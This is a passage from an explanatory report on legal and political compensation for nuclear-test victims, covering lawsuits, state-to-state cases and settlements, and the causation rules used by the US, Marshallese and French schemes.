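Paul Wolfson, a lawyer for the islanders, argued that the government could now take property and escape its constitutional duty to pay by "stripping the courts of jurisdiction", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Supreme Court* reported. In April 2010 the Supreme Court declined the case without comment. The refusal did not decide the constitutional question, but it left the Marshallese with no obvious way to raise it again. Thousands of islanders who had sued over illness rather than land had already lost in 1989, when another appeals court applied the same clause.

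### Too late in Britain

The obstacle in the British veterans' case was the passage of time, not a settlement. Some 1,011 claimants, including men from New Zealand and Fiji, sued the Ministry of Defence, most of them in December 2004, more than 45 years after the tests.

In England a person has three years to sue over an injury, counted from the injury or, if later, from when they first knew it was attributable to something the defendant did. Parliament added the second starting point in 1963, after judges found that workers with a lung disease caused by dust could lose their right to sue before they knew they were ill. The later start helps people whose cancers take decades to appear, but it is difficult to decide when a suspicion becomes knowledge.

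The veterans said they had not known until June 2007, when they received a study by Dr Rowland, a New Zealand scientist. It reported an abnormal rate of chromosome damage in the blood of 50 New Zealand veterans whose ships had been no closer to the explosions than most of the claimants. Mr Justice Foskett let all ten test cases continue in 2009. He found that five were in time and waived the time limit for the other five. He also suggested mediation and warned against a "false dawn", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Nuclear test veterans appeal to be heard by Supreme Court* (2011). The Court of Appeal then ruled that nine of the ten were too late.

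Those nine lost again, by four judges to three, in the UK Supreme Court's *Ministry of Defence v AB and others* (2012). Lord Wilson, for the majority, held that people know enough once they reasonably believe in a link firmly enough to start investigating a claim, even if they lack evidence that would persuade a court. He also thought claimants could not sue and then say they had not yet known, since they have to sign a statement that they believe the facts in their claim.

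Under this test, the men's own campaigning counted against them. Ken McGinley had chaired the veterans' association from 1983 and published a book about his illnesses in 1991. Another claimant, Mr Noone, had told *The Guardian* in 1983 that radiation had caused his skin condition, and the court found that he had sued 18 years too late. Archie Hart, whose ship had monitored the fallout from two explosions in 1956, had suspected since at least 1973 that radiation caused the benign tumours all over his body. Mr Ayres was less than two months late. Doctors had diagnosed his prostate cancer in December 2003, and the three-year time limit started at once because he already believed that radiation could cause such illnesses.

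Lord Wilson gave two reasons for time limits, which go back to 1540 in English law. They protect defendants from stale claims and bring cases to court while the evidence still exists. Both reasons carry some weight here, since many of the witnesses had died. But the ministry held most of the documents and had lost or destroyed some of them, so the evidence argument is weaker than for an ordinary defendant.

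Judges may waive the limit, but the majority refused because the claims had no real prospect of success. The veterans' own barrister had conceded that they still lacked evidence for a credible case that the tests had caused their illnesses. A veteran who suspected radiation was therefore likely to run out of time to sue before he had the evidence he needed.

The three dissenting judges, Lord Phillips, Lady Hale and Lord Kerr, held that knowledge must rest on facts. No known facts supported the men's belief when they sued in 2004, so in the dissenters' view the three-year time limit had not started to run. Lord Phillips nevertheless agreed that the claims had no reasonable prospect of success, so even if the men had won on the time limit, they would probably have lost on causation. Two years after the judgment, the government secretly reviewed the Kiritimati readings. The review would have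 weakened the ministry's denial of any exposure, but readings that low would hardly have proved what caused any one cancer.

The case did have effects outside court. The ministry built its Merlin database to fight the claim, and since 2025 the database has given campaigners records they could never see before. Hart met Burnham while campaigning, and Burnham described Hart's illness to Parliament in November 2026 when he set out the plans for the independent panel.

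### States against states in The Hague

People harmed by a foreign state's tests can also ask their own government to act for them. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, but only if both have accepted its authority. This route did not help the people of French Polynesia, because their own government, France, conducted the tests.

Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in May 1973 over its atmospheric tests in the Pacific, which were dropping fallout on their territory. Both asked the court to declare the tests unlawful, and Australia also asked it to order France to stop. Neither asked for compensation. France replied that it had never accepted the court's authority over national defence, and it did not appear. In June the judges voted eight to six that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries while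 the case was pending. France started a new series the following month.

In 1974 the French president and his ministers said publicly several times that atmospheric testing would end after that summer's series. In the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Australia's claim "no longer had any object". The judges reasoned that Australia's real aim had been to end the tests, and that the French statements were legally binding promises even though France had not made them to Australia directly. The court therefore saw no remaining dispute and did not rule on whether the tests had been lawful. New Zealand's case ended the same way on the same day.

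The ruling had some merit, because it turned France's political announcement into a legal obligation and avoided an order that France might well have disregarded, as it had the last one. Four of the dissenting judges objected in a joint opinion that Australia had asked for a ruling on legality and was entitled to one. Their objection matters most for compensation, because a finding that the tests were unlawful would have been the natural basis for later claims over the damage already done.

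The cloud from the Centaure test reached Tahiti in July 1974, while the case was pending. The interim order covered only the territory of the states that had sued, so it would not have protected the Tahitians even if France had obeyed it. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to the end of atmospheric testing. The French president's office said the programme had reached the stage where it could move underground, which suggests that the engineers were ready anyway. France withdrew its general acceptance of the court's authority in January 1974 and has never renewed it.

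The 1974 judgments allowed Australia and New Zealand to return to the court if anything undermined the basis of the decision. In May 1995 France agreed to exercise "utmost restraint", according to The Lawyer's *Nuclear Testing. Timetable of Events*, and in June President Chirac announced a new series of underground tests. New Zealand asked the court to reopen its case. In September the judges refused by twelve votes to three, because the 1974 decision had concerned only atmospheric tests. Judge Weeramantry, dissenting, argued that New Zealand's 1973 complaint was about radioactive contamination from any kind of test. France had exploded the first bomb of the series before the ruling. After protests around the world, it stopped at six tests instead of the planned eight.

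In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice in The Hague. It claimed that they had broken a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament, and did not ask for compensation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 places this duty on its members, and the Marshall Islands argued that customary international law extends it to other states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general authority, so the cases against the other six, including the United States, never began.

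In October 2016 the court dismissed all three remaining cases, finding that no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The vote was nine to seven for India and Pakistan. For Britain it was eight to eight, and the court's president broke the tie with his casting vote. The majority held that a dispute exists only if the other state knew, or must have known, that the applicant opposed its conduct. The Marshall Islands had urged the nuclear powers to negotiate at two international conferences, but its statements there were too general to identify what any one of them had done wrong.

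The rule has a sensible purpose, since a state should hear a complaint before it has to answer it in court. But half the judges in the British case would have let it proceed. One of them, James Crawford, objected that the court had not previously required the other side to be aware of the disagreement, and that a disagreement can take shape at a conference as well as in an exchange of letters. A specific diplomatic note before filing would probably have met the court's test. A parallel suit in the United States failed in 2017, when an appeals court held that American courts cannot enforce the treaty's disarmament clause.

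A diplomatic note would no longer be enough to bring a nuclear case against Britain. In February 2017 it changed its terms for accepting the International Court of Justice's authority to exclude disputes connected with nuclear weapons, unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also take part. Its terms already excluded disputes with Commonwealth members, including Australia and Kiribati, where it had carried out its Australian and Pacific tests.

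## Lump-sum settlements that ended the claims

A government that cannot take a testing state to court can still negotiate with it. International law lets a state adopt its citizens' claims as its own, which lawyers call espousal, and the state then controls them. It can accept less than the victims want or trade the claims for something else, generally without needing their consent, and it decides who gets the money. Victims can benefit because they don't have to prove their case in a foreign court. But the two governments have to agree on a sum before anyone knows how much harm the test caused, which can take fifty years to find out.

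### Two million dollars for Japan

Fallout from Bravo also landed on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men on board. They came home with radiation burns in March 1954, and tuna prices in Japan fell.

The idea of a single payment came from a Japanese official, according to a cable that Allison (1954), the US ambassador, sent from Tokyo that April. Japan's government would divide the money among the hospitals, the boat's owner, the fishing industry and other claimants. Allison thought a lump sum would quickly end the agitation over the boat and avoid a precedent for paying the fishing industry's indirect losses, which might have exposed the United States to continuing claims in Japan and elsewhere.

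In May the embassy proposed $150,000, while Japan put the damage at just over $7 million. Drumright (1954), in *Compensation for Japanese Injured in Bikini Incident*, told the Secretary of State that only about $800,000 of that was direct damage. The rest was lost profits, depressed prices and government spending. A cable to the State Department (1954) from the same week contains Japan's legal argument that the United States had failed to fix an adequate danger area and to take sufficient precautions.

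Allison thought the problem was mainly political, and the later bargaining supports his view. In June President Eisenhower approved up to $1 million from existing security aid, which Stassen had requested in *Special Compensatory Relief and Rehabilitation Assistance for Japan* (1954). Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died in September. In October McClurkin, a State Department official, wrote in *OCB Meeting on October 27* (1954) that $1 million would "no longer do the trick". The department's lawyers feared that a joint legal investigation with Japan "might set dangerous precedents", and recommended paying up to $2 million to settle without one. So part of the second million paid for leaving the question of liability unresolved.

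Allison (1954) reported in December that Japan's Foreign Office believed the United States was legally liable but did not want to press the point. The Foreign Office tried and failed to have the reference to liability removed from the draft, then accepted it ten days later. In *Bikini Compensation*, Robertson (1954) advised Washington to settle for $2 million because Japan's new government, which had no majority and had promised elections, was unlikely to take less, and because New Year was the traditional time in Japan for settling accounts.

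The two governments exchanged notes on 4 January 1955, ten months after the test. The United States offered the money ex gratia and "without reference to the question of legal liability", according to the text circulated to the US Atomic Energy Commission in *Compensation to the Japanese Government* (McCool, 1956). Japan accepted it in full settlement of every claim by its government and citizens over the 1954 tests in the Marshall Islands. This included claims by fishermen on boats other than the *Lucky Dragon* who had not yet fallen ill, and the notes had no clause for reopening the settlement.

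Japan's cabinet gave about three-quarters of the money to the tuna industry. The fishermen received about $5,500 each on average, but many Marshallese came to believe that the 23 men had shared the whole $2 million, and understandably resented it. Congress paid the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and Ailinginae about twice as much each as the fishermen received, but not until 1964. Washington wanted to keep Japan's government friendly during the Cold War, while the Marshallese at that time had no government of their own to bargain for them.

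### What the Marshall Islands signed

By 1983 the Marshallese had their own government, which signed the Section 177 Agreement on 25 June that year. The agreement took effect in October 1986 together with the Compact of Free Association, the treaty that made the islands self-governing and left their defence to the United States. In the Compact, the US government accepted responsibility for compensation owed to Marshallese citizens, which it had refused to do for Japan.

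The Marshallese government had to invest the $150 million in American securities through an American fund manager and aim to earn $18 million a year, a 12 per cent return. At that rate, the earnings would pay out $270 million over 15 years and leave the original sum intact for later generations. The agreement set out in advance how the earnings would be divided.

| Planned use of the fund's earnings, 1986–2001 | $ million |
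|---|---|
| People of Bikini | 75 |
| People of Enewetak | 48.75 |
| People of Rongelap | 37.5 |
| People of Utrik | 22.5 |
| Nuclear Claims Tribunal, for awards | 45.75 |
| Nuclear Claims Tribunal, running costs | 7.5 |
| Health care | 30 |
| Medical and radiological monitoring | 3 |

Four atolls would therefore receive about two-thirds of the money whatever the tribunal decided. Everyone else, including the people of Ailuk whom the Americans had left in the fallout, could claim only from the tribunal's $45.75 million, which also had to cover awards for damaged land. If the fund's earnings fell short, the manager had to make up the difference out of the fund itself, so the Marshallese bore all the investment risk.

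In return, the Marshallese government settled all claims connected with the tests, "past, present and future", for itself and its citizens. It had to end any case against the United States in its own courts and cancel any judgment already won there. It promised to reimburse the United States, up to $150 million, if anybody sued later. That limit equals the entire fund, so everybody else's compensation could in principle have paid for a successful lawsuit by one group of islanders. The Marshallese government also took over responsibility for controlling the use of contaminated land.

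*Forgotten Fallout*, by the journalist Shrager, puts the total value of the American lawsuits that the agreement ended at $7.1 billion, which would make the fund about 2 per cent of what the islanders had asked for. Claimants usually ask for more than they expect to get, and some of these claims would probably have failed, as Enewetak's property claim already had. Cancer patients in Utah won at trial but ended up with nothing from the courts. Guaranteed money in 1986 was therefore worth having, but the agreement contains no estimate of the damage from which the $150 million could have been calculated.

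The Marshallese negotiated from a weak position. They were seeking self-government from the same state they were suing, and the United States offered self-government and a settlement of the claims in one package. If they had refused, they would have remained a US trust territory, at least for a time. They also knew much less about the damage than the Americans did. *Addressing Nuclear Legacy in the Marshall Islands* (Narita and Abe 2026), a paper for the UN's office in Micronesia, describes the talks as marked by "profound information asymmetry", particularly about health risks and contamination. In the agreement, the US government described its radiological survey of the northern islands as its best effort and stated that the Marshallese had received it. They had received the survey, but many files on the individual tests were still secret.

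### The petition for changed circumstances

Both sides knew that more damage might come to light, and Article IX of the agreement lets the Marshall Islands ask Congress for more money if it does. The Marshall Islands must show that the loss or damage from the tests arose or came to light after October 1986, that it could not reasonably have been identified by then, and that it makes the settlement "manifestly inadequate". Congress doesn't have to pay even if a request meets all three conditions. No court or arbitrator has a role, so Congress decides whether the United States owes more.

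The Marshall Islands filed its petition in September 2000. *Petitions and Memorials* (2000), in the Congressional Record, describes the $150 million as a "politically determined settlement" and not a good-faith assessment of the claims. In the Marshallese view, the United States had accepted that the sum was provisional, because it had agreed to a tribunal that would determine the real damage and a procedure for Congress to judge later whether the money was enough.

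The petition asked for $50 million for clinics and equipment, $45 million a year for 50 years to run a health programme, and the unpaid part of the tribunal's awards. The total was about $3.3 billion, including a 2001 award to Bikini, and more than two-thirds of it was for health care. The existing programme had received $2 million a year since 1986, with no adjustment for inflation. By the petition's calculation, this came to $14 per patient per month, compared with $230 for similar care in the United States.

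To show that circumstances had changed, the Marshallese government relied on several kinds of evidence, which the Congressional Research Service sets out:

- In the early 1990s the United States declassified the explosive yields of the 66 tests other than Bravo. Marshallese experts argued from these that dangerous fallout had reached many more than four atolls.
- When the two sides agreed the Compact, the accepted limit for public exposure was 5 mSv a year. By 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency was recommending 0.15 mSv for cleaned-up sites, which would make the clean-up far more expensive.
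- The fund had earned about $160 million by 2001 instead of the planned $270 million. It lost 15 per cent of its value in 1987, the year of a stock market crash.

The State, Energy and Defense departments answered jointly in November 2004. They argued that poor investment returns and high medical costs are not injuries from nuclear testing, so Article IX does not apply to them. They denied that the atolls further south had received dangerous fallout, citing a 1994 survey that the Marshallese government had commissioned and its parliament had rejected. On clean-up, they replied that the general American limit for public exposure was still 1 mSv a year, and that people living on the cleaned-up atolls were receiving less than 0.15 mSv. They also thought the tribunal had been too generous because it paid for illnesses that American schemes don't recognise.

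The American reading is more natural on the fund's returns, because the agreement put the risk of low returns on the Marshallese. The Congressional Research Service also doubted the argument about standards, since 0.15 mSv is a guideline that US agencies apply case by case, and they generally clean up American weapons sites to 1 mSv. The evidence of wider fallout fits Article IX much better, because the United States kept it secret until after the settlement. But it is hard to show that this fallout made people ill on a scale that nobody expected. Land and colleagues later estimated about 170 extra cancers in all, which suggests that it did not.

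Scientists already knew in 1986 that radiation causes cancers decades later, so most of the illness that appeared after the settlement was foreseeable. The changed-circumstances clause does not cover foreseeable illness, even if nobody had set aside enough money to pay for it. The main trouble in the Marshall Islands was that an expected harm cost more than the fund could pay.

House and Senate committees held hearings in 2005. The administration again called the settlement "full and final", and the Senate committee took no further action, according to the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2010).

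Senators then proposed a much smaller package. Their 2007 bill offered ex gratia help in four areas: monitoring of Runit Dome, a concrete cap over contaminated soil at Enewetak; $2 million a year for health care; a new study of the tests' health effects; and access for Marshallese workers to the scheme that compensates American nuclear weapons workers. Up to 500 islanders and other Micronesians may have worked for the US nuclear programme. The scheme excluded them because they were not US citizens, although some had cleaned up the same test sites as Americans who could claim. *Republic of the Marshall Islands* (2007), the hearing record of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, shows that the administration opposed the first three measures and was still reviewing the fourth. Its witness cited the "full and final resolution" of all claims as an objection even to including the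 workers.

The bill lapsed, partly because the Marshallese government changed before approving a revised text. Senator Jeff Bingaman reintroduced it in 2010 and warned that the weaker US budget would make it harder to pass. In 2012 Congress required regular monitoring of the dome but left out the other three measures.

### Compact money without the word compensation

The United States also gives the Marshall Islands general aid under the Compact, and the two governments renegotiate it about every twenty years. In the 2003 negotiations, the tests hardly came up. In their *Statement of the Peoples of Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap and Utrik* (2003), the four communities told Congress that a newcomer could read the American negotiator's entire 11-page testimony without learning that the tests had happened. The administration later cited the resulting aid, $1.5 billion over twenty years, as a reason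 not to pay more for nuclear harm.

The Marshallese had more leverage at the next renewal because the United States wanted to keep its military position in the Pacific as China's influence grew. They asked for an apology and the unpaid balance of the tribunal's awards. According to Shrager, the State Department would not let its negotiators designate any funds as compensation for the nuclear legacy. Joseph Yun, the lead American negotiator, told Congress in July 2023 that legal responsibility had been "settled in the 1980s", but said in an interview that the United States still had moral and political responsibilities.

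The two governments signed the new agreements on 16 October 2023, and Congress approved them in March 2024. The agreements provide about $2.3 billion over twenty years, including $700 million for a trust fund that the Marshallese government can use for what the agreements call extraordinary needs. These include health and environmental problems in the atolls affected by testing, but also needs unrelated to the tests, such as those caused by climate change. In November 2025 the government began using the fund to pay every citizen living in the country about $200 a quarter.

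Yun's distinction between legal and moral responsibility let both sides sign. The Marshallese got several times the original settlement, though inflation had greatly reduced the dollar's value, and nobody has to prove a radiation dose or a diagnosis to benefit. The United States admitted nothing and kept its 1986 release from claims intact. But because every resident gets the same payment, a cancer patient from Rongelap receives as much as a healthy newcomer to the capital, and the payments fall far short of what the tribunal awarded. Marshallese who have emigrated, many to the United States, don't get the quarterly payment.

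### Britain paid Australia, and France has not settled with Algeria

Britain and Australia reached their settlement in 1993, after an earlier one had failed. In 1968 Australia had released Britain from further responsibility for Maralinga, the main test site in South Australia, based on a British clean-up and a British report on what remained. In 1984 Australian government scientists found far more plutonium there than the report had described, and in 1985 the Royal Commission concluded that Britain should pay for a new clean-up.

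Britain could have relied on the 1968 release to refuse payment, and it resisted for some years. It eventually paid £20 million, again ex gratia and in full and final settlement, and Australia took on any further claims about the sites. Britain's payment covered less than half of the new clean-up, which cost about A$108 million, and Australian taxpayers paid the rest. The Australian government separately paid A$13.5 million to the Maralinga Tjarutja, the Aboriginal owners of the land.

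Australia got the 1968 release reopened even though it had no clause for changed circumstances. The Marshall Islands' settlement had such a clause, but the Marshallese got nothing under it. Australia had its own radiation laboratory, the findings of a public inquiry, and an ally that wanted to avoid a long dispute over plutonium. The Marshallese petition relied mostly on data that the United States had collected and released, and the United States then disputed what the data meant. Britain also faced a much smaller bill, tens of millions of pounds compared with the $3.3 billion sought from Congress.

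France and Algeria have never reached a settlement over France's nuclear tests in the Sahara. The Évian Accords of March 1962, which ended the Algerian war, let France keep using its test sites for five years, and it carried out 11 of its 17 tests there after Algeria's independence. The accords did not deal with clean-up, illness or compensation. Algeria has therefore received no lump sum, but it has not given up its citizens' claims either. In theory that leaves it better placed than the Marshall Islands, but it has no court in which to bring the claims, and individual Algerians can only apply to France for compensation under the Morin law.

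Algerian governments have pressed harder for maps of the buried waste than for money, which makes sense because nobody could reliably price the clean-up without knowing what is buried. In April 2021 Algeria's army chief asked his French counterpart for the maps and for help with decontamination. In December 2025 the lower house of Algeria's parliament voted for a bill that lists the tests among the crimes of French colonial rule and demands reparation. An Algerian law cannot make France pay, but it may make it harder for a future Algerian government to accept a small ex gratia sum and close the matter.

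## Deciding whose illness counts

Every fund or settlement still needs a rule for deciding which patients to pay, because doctors cannot tell a cancer caused by fallout from any other cancer. No other design choice affects as many people as this rule. France accepted 2 per cent of claims under one version of its rule and 44 per cent under a later one, for the same tests and nearly the same list of illnesses.

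### Probability of causation

Epidemiologists start from the excess relative risk, which is the number of extra cases divided by the number that would have occurred anyway. A value of 1 means that radiation doubled the rate of the disease. The probability of causation, the estimated chance that radiation caused a given patient's cancer, follows from it:

probability of causation = excess relative risk ÷ (1 + excess relative risk)

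If 10,100 people in an exposed population get cancer and 10,000 of them would have got it without the tests, the excess relative risk is 100 ÷ 10,000, or 0.01. The probability of causation is 0.01 ÷ 1.01, just under 1 per cent. Every patient is assigned that same chance that fallout caused their cancer, including the 100 whom it did make ill, because their cancers can't be distinguished from the others. If a court requires proof that fallout more probably than not caused the illness, the probability must exceed 50 per cent, which means an excess relative risk above 1. The court would compensate nobody, even if both sides agreed that the tests had made 100 people ill.

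Land and colleagues estimate that the Marshallese average is not much higher, at about 1.6 per cent, but the figure for an individual patient depends on the dose, the organ, the patient's age at exposure, the time since then and, for lung cancer, heavily on smoking. Computer programs can combine these factors for one person. The formula also counts only extra cases, which is a known weakness. If radiation brings on a cancer at 55 that would otherwise have appeared at 65, the patient loses ten years of health but the lifetime number of cases stays the same. The true chance that radiation played some part may therefore be higher than the formula gives, though nobody can say by how much.

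One solution is to pay each patient in proportion to the probability that radiation caused their illness. In the example, everyone would get 1 per cent of their loss, and total payments would equal the harm. Britain's nuclear industry has a similar scheme for its workers, who get a quarter of full compensation at a probability of 20 per cent and all of it at 50 per cent. That suits people with high recorded doses, but in a population where everyone's probability is 1 per cent, nobody would qualify for even the lowest payment.

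The schemes for people harmed by tests mostly use a presumption of causation instead, which treats an illness as caused by the tests once the claimant meets set conditions. Officials can still refuse a claim by disproving the link if the presumption is rebuttable, but not if it is irrebuttable.

### The rules compared

The table sets out the American, Marshallese and French rules. The American column covers only RECA's fallout claims, as Congress widened them in July 2025. The Marshallese rules come from the Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal Act 1987* (1987), as later amended. The older French rules come from the law and decree reprinted in CIVEN's *Rapport d'activité 2024* (2025). The last column gives the French reform, on which parliament held its final vote on 1 December 2026.

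| | RECA since 2025 | Nuclear Claims Tribunal | Morin law from the end of 2018 | Morin law as reformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illnesses | 19 types of cancer | A list in regulations; others with proof | 23 cancers and related diseases | A list set by decree |
| Place | Utah, New Mexico, Idaho, parts of Nevada and Arizona | Anywhere in the Marshall Islands | All of French Polynesia; limited zones in the Sahara | All of Polynesia up to 1974, then the test atolls and monitored zones; Sahara unchanged |
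| Dates | 1951–1962; from 1944 in New Mexico | July 1946 to August 1958 | Polynesia 1966–1998; Sahara 1960–1967 | Unchanged |
| Minimum stay | One year, or all of July 1962 | None | None | Six months in Polynesia up to 1974; otherwise none |
| Dose | Ignored | Ignored for listed illnesses | CIVEN can refuse if below 1 mSv in every year | Ignored |
| Claimant must prove | Residence and diagnosis | Presence and diagnosis | Presence and diagnosis | Presence and diagnosis |

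The lists of illnesses differ, although they rest on much the same science. RECA covers pancreatic cancer, which France leaves out. For people exposed to fallout, it does not cover kidney and rectal cancers, which are on the French list. The Tribunal's list also includes non-cancerous conditions such as benign thyroid nodules.

### Why Utah counts and Rongelap does not

RECA requires little proof from people who lived in the areas it covers. Someone who lived in Salt Lake City for a year in the 1950s and later had colon cancer needs old records and a diagnosis, but doesn't have to show a radiation dose. Before 2025 the law required two years of residence and covered only some counties of Utah, Nevada and Arizona. It now also pays people who lived near waste from the bomb programme in parts of Missouri, Kentucky, Tennessee and Alaska. Claims have to reach the Justice Department by the end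 of 2027.

Under a presumption without a dose test, eligibility depends heavily on where Congress draws the boundary. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that some of the highest thyroid doses from the Nevada tests had occurred in Idaho and Montana. Idaho joined the scheme in 2025, and Montana is still outside it. In 2005 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that Congress drop the boundary and judge claims from anywhere in the country by probability of causation, but Congress kept it. The committee had also warned that very few people would qualify under its proposal, because fallout was unlikely to have been a substantial cause of most people's cancers.

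RECA's list of eligible downwind areas has never included the Marshall Islands. RECA does pay people who took part on site in atmospheric tests, including those in the Pacific, so an American who served at Bikini can claim but a Marshallese who lived downwind of it cannot. A Rongelap evacuee with an external dose of about 1,300 mSv has no claim under RECA, while an Idaho resident with a thousandth of that dose may have one. The United States justifies this by pointing to the Section 177 Agreement, which gave the Marshallese their own tribunal. That was a reasonable answer until the tribunal ran out of money.

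### The Tribunal's presumption

The Act required the Tribunal, after public hearings, to publish a list of illnesses "irrebuttably presumed" to result from the tests, and to review it at least once a year. Anyone with a listed illness qualified if they had been in the country between 1 July 1946 and 19 August 1958, even for a day or in the womb. People on the southern atolls therefore had the same right as people from Rongelap.

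For an unlisted illness, claimants had to show a significant statistical relationship between a dose like theirs and that illness in human populations. Evidence about groups was enough, and it is much easier to supply than evidence of what caused one person's tumour. Children of women who had been in the islands during the tests could also claim for listed illnesses, but received half the normal award unless they satisfied the Tribunal that the tests were the cause. This was a crude form of proportional payment, since the award was lower where the link was weaker.

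Claimants had free help from a Public Advocate, and another official, the Defender of the Fund, could argue against claims. But the defender could do little to contest a claim for a listed illness. Based on Land and colleagues' average, only about one cancer award in sixty would have gone to someone made ill by fallout. The dose records would not have distinguished that person from the other 59, so the Tribunal could not have paid one without paying them all. Because it was dividing a fixed sum, each award left less for the others.

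### How France changed its mind

The original Morin law of January 2010 gave claimants a presumption of causation if they had a listed illness and had been in a specified area during a specified period. The state could rebut it by showing that the risk from the tests was "negligible". CIVEN took this to mean a probability of causation below 1 per cent, which it calculated with an American program adapted to French conditions.

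The 1 per cent threshold was strict because the doses were low, even though a civil court's threshold is 50 per cent. Among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a dose of 1,000 mSv raised the rate of solid tumours by very roughly half. On that basis, it takes about 20 mSv to reach a 1 per cent probability that radiation caused a tumour, which is more than most official dose estimates for Polynesia. The calculation also included smoking, alcohol and obesity, which could lower a claimant's probability further.

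A law of December 2013 extended the scheme from certain zones to all of Polynesia. It also transferred decisions from the defence minister to CIVEN, which had previously only advised the minister. CIVEN began making decisions in March 2015. The acceptance rate rose from 2 to 8 per cent, so the independent committee and the larger eligible area helped few people while the 1 per cent test remained.

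In February 2017 Parliament deleted the negligible-risk exception without replacing it. In June the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, concluded that CIVEN could now refuse a qualifying claim only by proving that the illness came exclusively from another cause, or that the claimant had received no radiation from the tests. Nobody can prove either in practice. Members of CIVEN resigned and the scheme stalled, according to the preamble of a reform bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. CIVEN made 23 decisions that year, down from 111 in 2016.

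A renewed CIVEN then adopted its own criterion, and from the start of 2018 it refused claimants whose dose from the tests had stayed below the public limit of 1 mSv a year. A commission chaired by Lana Tetuanui, a Polynesian senator, and half made up of members of parliament endorsed this threshold in November, and Parliament wrote it into the law at the end of December.

| Period | Test for refusing a qualifying claim | All decisions | Accepted | Accepted among qualifying claims |
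|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 to March 2015 | Probability below 1%; minister decides | 862 | 17 (2%) | – |
| March 2015 to end of 2016 | Probability below 1%; CIVEN decides | 154 | 13 (8%) | 11% |
| 2017 | None that CIVEN could meet after February | 23 | 1 (4%) | – |
| 2018 | Dose below 1 mSv a year | 266 | 145 (55%) | 56% |
| 2019 to 2023 | Same | 1,297 | 631 (49%) | 55% |
| 2024 | Same | 575 | 169 (29%) | 41% |

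These percentages are calculated from the counts in CIVEN's report. The last column leaves out people who failed the conditions of illness, place or date. Pollen and colleagues write that refusals exceeded 88 per cent before "the introduction of presumptive causation", but the Morin law had a presumption from the first day. The refusal rate changed because of how easily officials could rebut it. Pollen and colleagues also give 1,026 recognised victims, probably transposing two digits, since CIVEN counts 1,206 accepted claims by the end of 2024, 230 of them ordered by courts.

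The 1 mSv test allowed far more people to qualify than the 1 per cent test, but it was stricter than the 2017 law, under which CIVEN could hardly refuse anyone. People who had applied before the 1 mSv test became law objected, and in January 2020 the Council of State ruled in their favour. Parliament overruled it in June with a clause in a law on the Covid crisis, but the Constitutional Council struck the clause down in December 2021. CIVEN re-examined 54 pending cases. Two people with the same cancer and dose could now get opposite decisions if one had applied in 2018 and the other in 2019.

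In 2024 CIVEN refused 163 claims for failing the basic conditions, almost all because the illness was not on the list. It refused another 243 based on dose alone. About a fifth of these 243 claimants were born in 1975 or later, after the atmospheric tests had ended, and had never worked at the test sites, so refusing them is easy to defend. Many of the other dose refusals depended on the official dose tables that Philippe and colleagues dispute.

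The law puts the burden of proof on CIVEN, but this has helped test-site workers more than ordinary residents. Apart from the cases that followed the 2021 ruling, everyone who overturned a refusal in the lower courts between 2022 and 2024 had worked at a test site. CIVEN has to show that a worker's radiation monitoring was adequate for the job, and sometimes it can't. For an ordinary resident, it produces the table for the island and year, and the judges have accepted it.

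### The 2026 reform

The Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à reconnaître les victimes* (2026), which the upper house passed in May, removes the dose test and gives claimants who meet the conditions an irrebuttable presumption that the tests exposed them to radiation. People whom CIVEN has already refused can apply again within six years, and relatives of recognised victims can claim for their own losses. The bill also tightens the residence rules, according to Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* (2026). The government tried and failed to rewrite the bill on the day of the final vote, as LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026) reported.

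The new law requires six months in Polynesia between July 1966 and December 1974, whereas the old one had no minimum stay. From 1975 it covers only the test atolls, Moruroa and Fangataufa, and zones that the state has monitored. On its wording, a sailor who spent four months at Moruroa during the atmospheric tests no longer qualifies, whatever his dose, while somebody who spent six months on a distant island with hardly any fallout does. Any rule based on place and time instead of dose will produce some odd results, but lawmakers could have avoided this one by exempting the test atolls from the six-month minimum. Ending the general presumption in 1974 makes more sense than the minimum stay, because the later tests were underground.

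### Two successful claims from Algeria

By the end of 2024 CIVEN had registered 3,661 claims, only 71 of them from residents of Algeria. Two of those 71 succeeded, one before CIVEN and one in court. Residents of mainland France, mostly former servicemen, had won 637 of their 1,534 claims, and residents of Polynesia had won 567 of 2,056, with many recent claims still pending.

The eligible area is much smaller for Algerians. All of Polynesia counts, an area as large as western Europe. In the Sahara, claimants must have been at one of the two test centres or in adjoining zones that a decree defines by compass bearings. The larger zone is a wedge 10 degrees wide that runs 350 kilometres east-south-east from the site near Reggane and covers about 10,700 square kilometres, less than 0.5 per cent of Algeria. The other runs east from In Ecker, where an underground explosion leaked in 1962. Zones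 like these can follow the main path of the fallout, but a family a few kilometres outside the line gets no presumption that radiation caused their illness, and nobody was measuring their dose.

The law also covers exposure only until the end of 1967, although the French army left contaminated equipment in the desert. Anyone who handled scrap from those sites in the 1970s is outside the scheme. Claimants need a laboratory analysis of the tumour and documents showing that they lived in the zone. Such documents are hard for herding families to produce sixty years later, even though CIVEN can accept sworn statements.

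Experience in Polynesia suggests that help with the forms matters as much as the rules. In January 2022 the French state set up a team there to find possible claimants and help them apply. Polynesians filed 814 claims in all the years up to 2022 and 747 in 2024 alone. CIVEN's report describes no such team for Algeria, from which it received two claims in 2024. CIVEN's new website has offered its forms in Arabic since early 2025. The 2026 reform removes the dose test for Algerians as well and sets no minimum stay, but it leaves their zones and dates unchanged.

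### A claimant with 0.8 millisieverts

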